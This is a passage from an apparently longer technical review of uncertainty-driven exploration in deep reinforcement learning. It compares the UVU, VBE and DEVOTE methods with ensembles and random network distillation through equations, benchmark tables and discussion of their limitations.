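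| 6 | 4.93 | 1.99 | 9.28 | 9.57 | 9.54 |
| 7 | 4.58 | 2.66 | 8.12 | 8.75 | 8.73 |
| 8 | 4.06 | 2.53 | 7.40 | 7.92 | 8.03 |
| 9 | 3.66 | 2.39 | 6.39 | 7.03 | 7.29 |
| 10 | 3.39 | 2.25 | 5.64 | 6.53 | 6.72 |

UVU and the ensemble of 35 are practically equal on the three smallest grids. UVU is slightly ahead on the three largest, although the 90% confidence intervals overlap at size 10. Zanger and colleagues presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), keeping the preprint's main claim that UVU matches large ensembles.

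Part of the test requires no knowledge of later steps. There are six colours but only four doors, each a different colour, so two of the six tasks are impossible and always return zero. The policy that collected the data received only possible tasks, so an impossible one is an unfamiliar combination of layout and colour. An agent that rejected the two impossible tasks and two others at random would score 1.5 times as much as one that rejected all four at random, or 8.25 on the smallest grid and 5.09 on the largest. UVU scored 10.54 and 6.72, so it must also have identified some of the possible tasks on which its policy would do badly. An ensemble of 3 networks scored 4.64 on the largest grid, below the 5.09 that rejecting the impossible tasks would achieve.

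### Why random network distillation scored below chance

The score of 2.25 for random network distillation means different things depending on whether the agent ranked tasks by the distillation error or by a novelty critic trained on that error. The paper's appendix implies, but does not state, that the agent used a novelty critic, because it defines the prior as an addition to the critic's output, and the prior is the only difference the paper mentions between this agent and the one that scored 5.64.

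The impossible tasks provide further evidence. The distillation networks receive the colour as an input, so their error should be high when the layout has no door of that colour. An agent that used this error directly should reject many of the impossible tasks and do better than chance. A novelty critic, however, has never trained on these combinations of colour and layout. If its output for them stays near zero, the agent would treat the impossible tasks as the most certain and keep them, which would explain a score below 3.39.

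The difference between 2.25 and 5.64 therefore most likely reflects the benefit of including untried actions, and the test includes no agent that clearly uses myopic uncertainty alone. Adding the prior achieves 97% of UVU's gain over random rejection on the smallest grid, but about two thirds on the largest. UVU's advantage over a well-designed novelty critic thus seems to grow as the grid gets larger and the missing data can be more steps away.

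### Network width and running time

The theory assumes infinite width, so Zanger and colleagues repeated the test on the largest grid with networks of different widths, using five random seeds. UVU's returns changed with width much as those of the ensemble and the agent that rejected tasks at random did. UVU's score therefore does not seem to require unusually wide networks. But wider networks also learn the task better, and they did not check whether half the squared gap equals the ensemble variance at any of these widths.

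Zanger and colleagues also timed UVU against ensembles of several sizes, with the ensemble members running in parallel, and report that UVU took substantially less time. The layer sizes in their appendix give a rough idea of the difference. Each Q-network has about 0.8 million weights, so an ensemble of 35 trains about 28 million. The UVU agent trains about 2.7 million, split between one Q-network and one network with 512 outputs for each action. It also stores the fixed network, which needs no training. The final layer of the UVU model holds more than a third of the trained weights, so the extra outputs add noticeably to the model's size, but far less than separate networks would.

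### Differences from practical training

The proofs make the same idealised assumptions about training as the theory of random network distillation, and Zanger and colleagues expect them to extend to finite steps and batches without major changes. The proofs also assume a fixed policy and targets computed from the network's current weights. In the experiments, the agent computed its targets from an older copy of the weights and changed its policy as its action-values improved. The changing policy is the more serious departure because the agent chooses its next actions partly from estimated rewards. Rewards therefore affect the uncertainty through the policy, although they cancel in the theorem.

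The theory does not cover feature learning either. Zanger and colleagues suggest combining UVU with methods that learn features by predicting future states, especially for hard exploration problems.

*An NTK Theory Approach to UCB Estimation in Semi-gradient TD Learning* (Wu, van der Vaart and colleagues, 2026) relaxes one of the assumptions by extending the theory to regularised TD learning, in which a penalty keeps the network from fitting its targets exactly. It derives an upper confidence bound on the value, which is an estimate plus a margin for uncertainty, and shows that a neural network can estimate this bound. In ordinary regression, such a penalty can represent noise in the labels, which UVU's gap does not account for.

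Outside the small chain, all the evidence for UVU comes from one family of grid worlds with compact state descriptions, a discount of 0.9 and a fixed dataset. The researchers tuned every method on the largest grid and did not test UVU on image inputs or continuous actions. They also did not use the gap to penalise unfamiliar actions during offline training. They had found no benefit from ensemble-based penalties in preliminary experiments, and they think their normalised networks already prevented most overestimation.

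The paper contains no exploration experiments either, although the gap seems well suited to exploration. Each output gives one random function over all state-action pairs, so an agent could pick an output $k$ and act on $Q + \varepsilon_k$ for a whole episode. It would then follow a consistent plan, as a bootstrapped DQN agent does. Wahab and colleagues' VBE uses the same synthetic reward to guide exploration.

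## Value-based novelty as a guide to exploration, 2026

VBE, short for "value bonuses with ensemble errors", uses the errors of random value functions to decide which action to try next. Wahab and colleagues developed it for a master's thesis dated 2023, before Zanger and colleagues posted UVU in May 2025. Wahab and colleagues presented VBE at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2025 and posted a preprint in February 2026. The two groups appear to have found the same synthetic reward independently.

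### Adding the largest error to the action-value

VBE keeps $k$ fixed random value functions $g_1,\dots,g_k$ and trains a predictor $u_i$ for each by TD learning on the matching synthetic reward. The bonus is the largest gap,

$$b(s,a) = \max_i\,|u_i(s,a) - g_i(s,a)|,$$

and the agent takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + c\,b(s,a)$, where the constant $c$ sets the scale. The task's own value network $Q$ trains as usual, with Double DQN, a variant of DQN that uses separate networks to select and evaluate the next action. VBE therefore replaces only the dithering.

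The bonus provides first-visit optimism because $u_i$ has not yet been trained to match $g_i$ at an untried action. The two networks start from independent random weights, so their outputs differ, and the absolute gap is positive whichever is larger. In an ensemble with prior functions, an untried action looks attractive only if the prior happens to be high there. Wahab and colleagues observe that it is easier to make two random functions differ than to make one random function take a high value.

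Taking the maximum raises the bonus further. If all starting outputs are independent with variance 1, the median starting bonus is 0.95 with one function and 3.0 with 20. Wahab and colleagues prove that a large enough $c$ makes the total at any given pair exceed a chosen value $q_{\max}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ before training. For networks with $n$ features in the last layer, scaled to length 1, the condition is

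$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{n}{\pi}}\;\frac{q_{\max} - z/\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{\ln(k/2) - \ln\ln(2/\delta)}},$$

where $z$ is the point that a standard Gaussian falls below with probability $\delta/2$. (The published statement omits the square root in the denominator, but the proof includes it.) With 50 features, 20 functions, $q_{\max}=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, $c$ has to be about 4.5. At this $\delta$ the result requires at least 6 functions, although fewer worked in some experiments. It also covers only the starting weights, so it doesn't rule out that training on other actions shrinks the bonus at an untried one.

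### What the next state contributes

The second proposition in the paper splits the bonus into two parts. Let $\epsilon_i(s,a)$ be the Bellman error of predictor $i$, meaning the difference between its estimate and its expected training target. Then

$$b(s,a) = \max_i\,\Big|\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(s',a') - g_i(s',a')\big] + \epsilon_i(s,a)\Big|.$$

Training on an action removes that action's own Bellman error but not the discounted gap at the next state-action pair. If two predictors have gaps of 1.2 and −2 at that next pair and the discount factor is 0.9, an action leading there still has a bonus of $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, based on the larger absolute gap, even when the action itself is perfectly fitted.

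Wahab's thesis concludes that an action's bonus reaches zero only when the errors at all later pairs are zero. This is true if every pair has a single outcome and the Bellman errors are zero. With random outcomes, a gap of 1.2 in one next state can cancel a gap of −1.2 in another. Using several functions makes it less likely that all the gaps cancel at once.

The bonus also depends on which policy supplies $a'$. VBE uses the action with the highest $Q$, excluding the bonus, because it is meant to measure uncertainty about the policy the agent will eventually follow. In the $L$/$R$ example, if this policy takes the familiar action $a$ after $R$, the gap at $R$ shrinks to zero. The agent then has no special reason to choose $R$, even though it would try $b$ if it reached the next state. Wahab and colleagues also tested including the bonus when selecting $a'$. This generally worked worse on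 DeepSea, and with several random functions the agent did not learn the best policy in the time available.

### The cost of a step

At each step, VBE updates the task's value network and one randomly chosen predictor, so training takes about twice the computation of Double DQN, whatever $k$ is. Each predictor trains on average once every $k$ steps, so a larger $k$ makes the bonus fade more slowly. Memory still grows with $k$, and the agent has to evaluate all the random functions and predictors to choose an action.

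VBE is closer to a single-model method on some tasks than on others, because the best number of functions, $k$, varies. With $k=1$, it needs one value network, one predictor and one fixed network, plus the older copies used for TD targets. This setting worked best on Puddle World, a navigation task, while $k=2$ worked best on a task where a car has to climb out of a valley. River Swim, where a fish swims against a current, and DeepSea with rewards both needed $k=20$. However large $k$ is, VBE has only one estimate of the task's values, whereas a bootstrapped ensemble has $k$.

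### VBE against earlier methods

The clearest evidence comes from the reward-free DeepSea grids on which VBE visited every cell. The thesis reports how many cells each agent visited in 10,000 episodes, with five runs per agent. Anti-concentrated confidence bonuses (ACB) trains an ensemble of linear models to predict fresh, zero-mean random noise. The models' outputs approach zero as data accumulate, and the largest remaining output is the bonus. Both ACB and random network distillation pass their bonuses to a novelty critic.

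| Agent | Ensemble size | Grid size 30 | Grid size 40 | Grid size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBE | 1 | 465 | 820 | 1,275 |
| Bootstrapped DQN with priors | 20 | 465 | 811 | 922 |
| VBE without TD learning of the errors | 20 | 386 | 615 | 884 |
| Random network distillation | None | 313 | 427 | 588 |
| DQN with one prior | 1 | 209 | 337 | 418 |
| ACB | 20 | 161 | 242 | 313 |

The agent in the third row does not pass its errors back, so comparing it with VBE isolates the effect of later steps. It found 69% of the cells on the largest grid, while VBE found them all with a single function. Wahab and colleagues suggest that bootstrapped DQN falls behind because it follows one member for a whole episode, and that member may not be optimistic about the unexplored regions.

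The comparison with the two bonus methods is less conclusive. When their critics chose $a'$ by the highest value including the bonus, both methods quickly learned the best policy on several DeepSea grids and beat VBE trained the same way. Wahab and colleagues traced this to the last layer's bias, a number added to every prediction for an action, which kept rising during training and so raised the values of untried actions too. The effect disappeared without a bias term, as in the table. These agents therefore explored untried actions by accident, but their failure elsewhere partly reflects the choice of target policy, because a novelty critic is unlikely to find a path to novelty when it evaluates a policy that ignores novelty bonuses.

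The main tests with rewards used neural networks in four small environments. VBE learned fastest and finished best in all of them. Random network distillation was competitive on River Swim and Puddle World but failed on the sparse-reward car task and in most runs on DeepSea. ACB was competitive only on Puddle World. Each method used its best settings for each environment, chosen from up to 12 combinations of bonus scale and ensemble size. With fixed features and linear value functions instead of neural networks, bootstrapped DQN was slightly better than VBE on DeepSea.

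An agent can do well on small tests like these for the wrong reason. In River Swim, the large reward is normally at the end with the highest input value. The usual randomly initialised networks tend to give higher outputs for higher inputs, so agents often favoured the correct direction before learning anything. Wahab and colleagues reversed the input to remove this advantage.

On six Atari games, with three runs of 25 million steps each, VBE consistently did better than bootstrapped DQN but had no clear advantage over random network distillation. Random network distillation performed about the same as VBE on Breakout, Pong and Q\*bert and slightly better on Pitfall!. On Gravitar it was well ahead at first but then fell back to VBE's level. No agent did well on Private Eye, and the set did not include Montezuma's Revenge. All the agents used a bonus scale of 10, but in a later test on Gravitar,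 VBE did much better with a scale of 1.

Wahab and colleagues say they know of no theory guaranteeing that the bonus disappears while both the task's policy and the exploring policy keep changing, but it disappeared in all of their experiments.

### Uncertainty that disappears between data points

In September 2026, Diaz-Bone and colleagues asked why methods based on value uncertainty work inconsistently in deep networks. They found three separate faults, in how the networks represent uncertainty, how training passes it back, and how the agent learns to pursue it. Their algorithm, DEVOTE, includes a remedy for each.

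The first fault appeared in the regression test, which had one input and three tight groups of 50 data points. An epistemic neural network lost its spread between the groups, and so did an ensemble of ten networks. The random prior networks were almost straight lines over this range. Since two points determine a line, a network that learns to cancel such a prior at the data also cancels it between the groups.

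DEVOTE instead builds each prior from random waves, called Fourier features:

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(\omega_i^\top x + \beta_i).$$

The frequencies $\omega_i$ are Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\ell$, and the shifts $\beta_i$ are uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. With many waves, the prior's values at two inputs a distance $d$ apart have a correlation of about $e^{-d^2/(2\ell^2)}$. This is 0.61 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.01 at $3\ell$, so data at one input give almost no information about the prior three length scales away. In the regression test, these priors kept the uncertainty high between the groups.

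The researchers also removed the middle third of the data along one input in eight standard regression datasets, then measured how often an unfamiliar, badly predicted input received a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. This happened 84% of the time for Fourier priors with a length scale of 0.25, compared with 75% for ordinary priors and 73% for a bootstrapped ensemble. But the ensemble's uncertainty correlated better with the size of the prediction error, at 0.30 compared with 0.18 for the Fourier priors. The Fourier priors therefore help an agent recognise unfamiliar inputs, but do not necessarily identify its worst predictions.

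### A random prior inside the learning target

In an ensemble with prior functions, the TD loss trains each network as if the reward were

$$r + \gamma\,g(s',a') - g(s,a).$$

Apart from its sign, the added term is the synthetic reward of VBE and UVU. Those methods learn from it separately, but here it acts as noise in the task's reward. Wahab and colleagues point out that multiplying the prior by $c$ to encourage exploration multiplies the variance of this term by $c^2$. VBE avoids this by applying $c$ only when the agent chooses an action.

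Diaz-Bone and colleagues measured the effect by freezing a partly trained policy for swinging up a pole on a cart and training only its value networks, with three seeds. They compared the networks' estimates with returns from simulated runs of the policy. With ordinary TD training, uncertainty was nearly the same in states the policy often visited and states it rarely reached. On a simulated running robot called Cheetah, ordinary training also greatly overestimated returns when the priors varied rapidly.

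Their remedy splits the estimate into parts with separate losses. For each random index $z$,

$$Q_z(s,a) = \bar Q(s,a) + e_z(s,a) + F_z(s,a), \qquad e_z = g_z + h_z.$$

The network $\bar Q$ learns the task's value from the ordinary reward. The corrector $h_z$ learns to output $-g_z$, so the residual $e_z$ approaches zero at recorded pairs and can stay large elsewhere. The network $F_z$ carries later residuals back by training towards

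$$\gamma\,\big[e_z(s',a') + F_z(s',a')\big].$$

If the networks are flexible enough, a solution to the split problem also minimises the ordinary TD loss for the same targets. The reverse is not true, because the ordinary loss depends only on the sum of the parts, so errors in different parts can cancel out.

This design accounts for untried actions because the target evaluates $e_z$ at the next action even if that action is not in the data. In the $L$/$R$ example, $F_z$ therefore passes the residual at $b$ back to $R$, as UVU does with its gap.

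The split loss separated visited from unvisited states much better on the cart and pole, and its value estimates were closer to the simulated returns. On Cheetah, it improved both measures of uncertainty at length scales of 2.5 and above, but not consistently at shorter ones. Both training methods still predicted values badly in some rarely visited states.

### Absolute residuals explore better but overstate uncertainty

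For exploration, DEVOTE replaces $e_z$ in the target with its absolute value. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that this gave a stronger and more stable signal and increased coverage in both of their continuous exploration tasks. They do not isolate the reason, but cancellation is a likely one. If an action leads to two unfamiliar pairs with residuals of 1 and −1, the signed total is $0.9 - 0.81 = 0.09$ and the absolute total is 1.71. An agent following the signed total for that index would have almost no incentive to explore those pairs.

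The sum of absolute residuals no longer measures the variance of a value. Independent residuals would partly cancel, so this sum overstates the uncertainty of long paths, as a sum of standard deviations does.

DEVOTE also can no longer treat each index as a plausible value function, as the signed version can. The absolute total indicates how much novelty lies ahead, but there is no reason to expect it to match the variance of an ensemble. VBE and UVU instead carry signed gaps back and remove the sign only at the end.

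### Networks that stop adapting

An exploring agent's goal keeps changing because each region loses its novelty once the agent has visited it. Neural networks can lose the ability to adapt to such changes, a problem known as loss of plasticity. One symptom is dormant neurons, which hardly respond to any input.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues showed this in a U-shaped maze without rewards, with five runs of 4 million steps per setting. As training continued, more neurons in the exploring policy became dormant, and the agent eventually stopped reaching new places. After 250,000 steps in one pair of runs, both agents had explored the area around the start. By 500,000 steps, the agent with the remedy had moved into the other corridor, while the agent without it had stayed in the area it had already explored.

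The remedy is a soft reset, which moves the weights part of the way towards a fresh random draw $\theta_0$:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\theta + \lambda\,\theta_0.$$

In the main experiments, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and a reset happens every 250,000 steps. Each reset affects only $F_z$ and the exploring policy, so the agent keeps what it has learned about the task. Stronger resets led to better coverage of the U-shaped maze. Dormant neurons can't fully explain this improvement, because a moderate reset almost eliminated them and the agent still explored too little.

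### The complete agent in five environments

DEVOTE builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a method for continuous actions that also rewards its policy for staying somewhat random. One policy maximises the estimated task value. A second policy maximises that value plus the average of $|e_z| + F_z$ over the indices, and it collects all the data. Unlike VBE, DEVOTE passes novelty back along the second policy.

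The index takes only eight values, so the uncertainty part works like a small ensemble of eight random functions, while the task's value still has a single estimate. DEVOTE is therefore between a single model and a full ensemble of value networks, but it has more parts to train than VBE with one function.

The researchers compared value-based novelty with plain SAC, random network distillation, an ensemble with prior functions, and SOMBRL, which uses uncertainty in a learned model of the environment. They built all the agents on SAC and used five seeds per environment. Three environments had no rewards, so they measured the share of cells, positions or velocities the agent reached. The other two offered an easy reward that could distract the agent from a harder goal. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving towards a goal, but a wall blocks the direct route. In PickAndPlace,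 a robot arm earns reward for lifting a cube, but it has to carry the cube to a target further to the side.

| Environment | DEVOTE | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, size 50, no reward | Equal to the best baseline | Better than SAC |
| Spiral maze, no reward | Highest coverage | Failed |
| Cheetah, no reward | Highest coverage | Better than SAC |
| AntMaze | Highest return | The only baseline to reach the goal |
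| PickAndPlace | Highest return | Lower coverage than SAC |

The ensemble with priors did well in the spiral maze but added little in the other two reward-free environments. SOMBRL improved on SAC in all three, though by less than DEVOTE in the maze and on Cheetah.

Removing DEVOTE's components one at a time showed that the split loss helped in all three reward-free environments. Soft resets mattered most in the spiral maze, where the unexplored region keeps shifting. On Cheetah, the Fourier priors and how residuals were learned and passed back mattered more. The priors made less difference on DeepSea because each cell has its own input, so almost any random function can distinguish them.

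The priors' length scale also needed tuning. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose it for each environment from four candidates, using a preliminary test of exploration. The best value was 1 in the spiral maze and 7.5 on Cheetah. They report no similar search for the baselines, so tuning may account for some of DEVOTE's lead.

The paper also does not compare DEVOTE with VBE or UVU, although its DeepSea test has the same grid size and number of steps as the largest one on which VBE visited every cell. It does not test random network distillation with the Fourier priors and soft resets either. The paper describes random network distillation's error as the same kind of residual that DEVOTE uses, so this comparison would have shown how much of the improvement comes from better priors and resets alone.

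Diaz-Bone and colleagues acknowledge that their study is mainly empirical and does not guarantee accurate uncertainty estimates or efficient exploration. It focuses on continuous control from compact state descriptions, not images. The Fourier priors assume that nearby inputs are similar, which may limit the method with higher-dimensional inputs or learned features.
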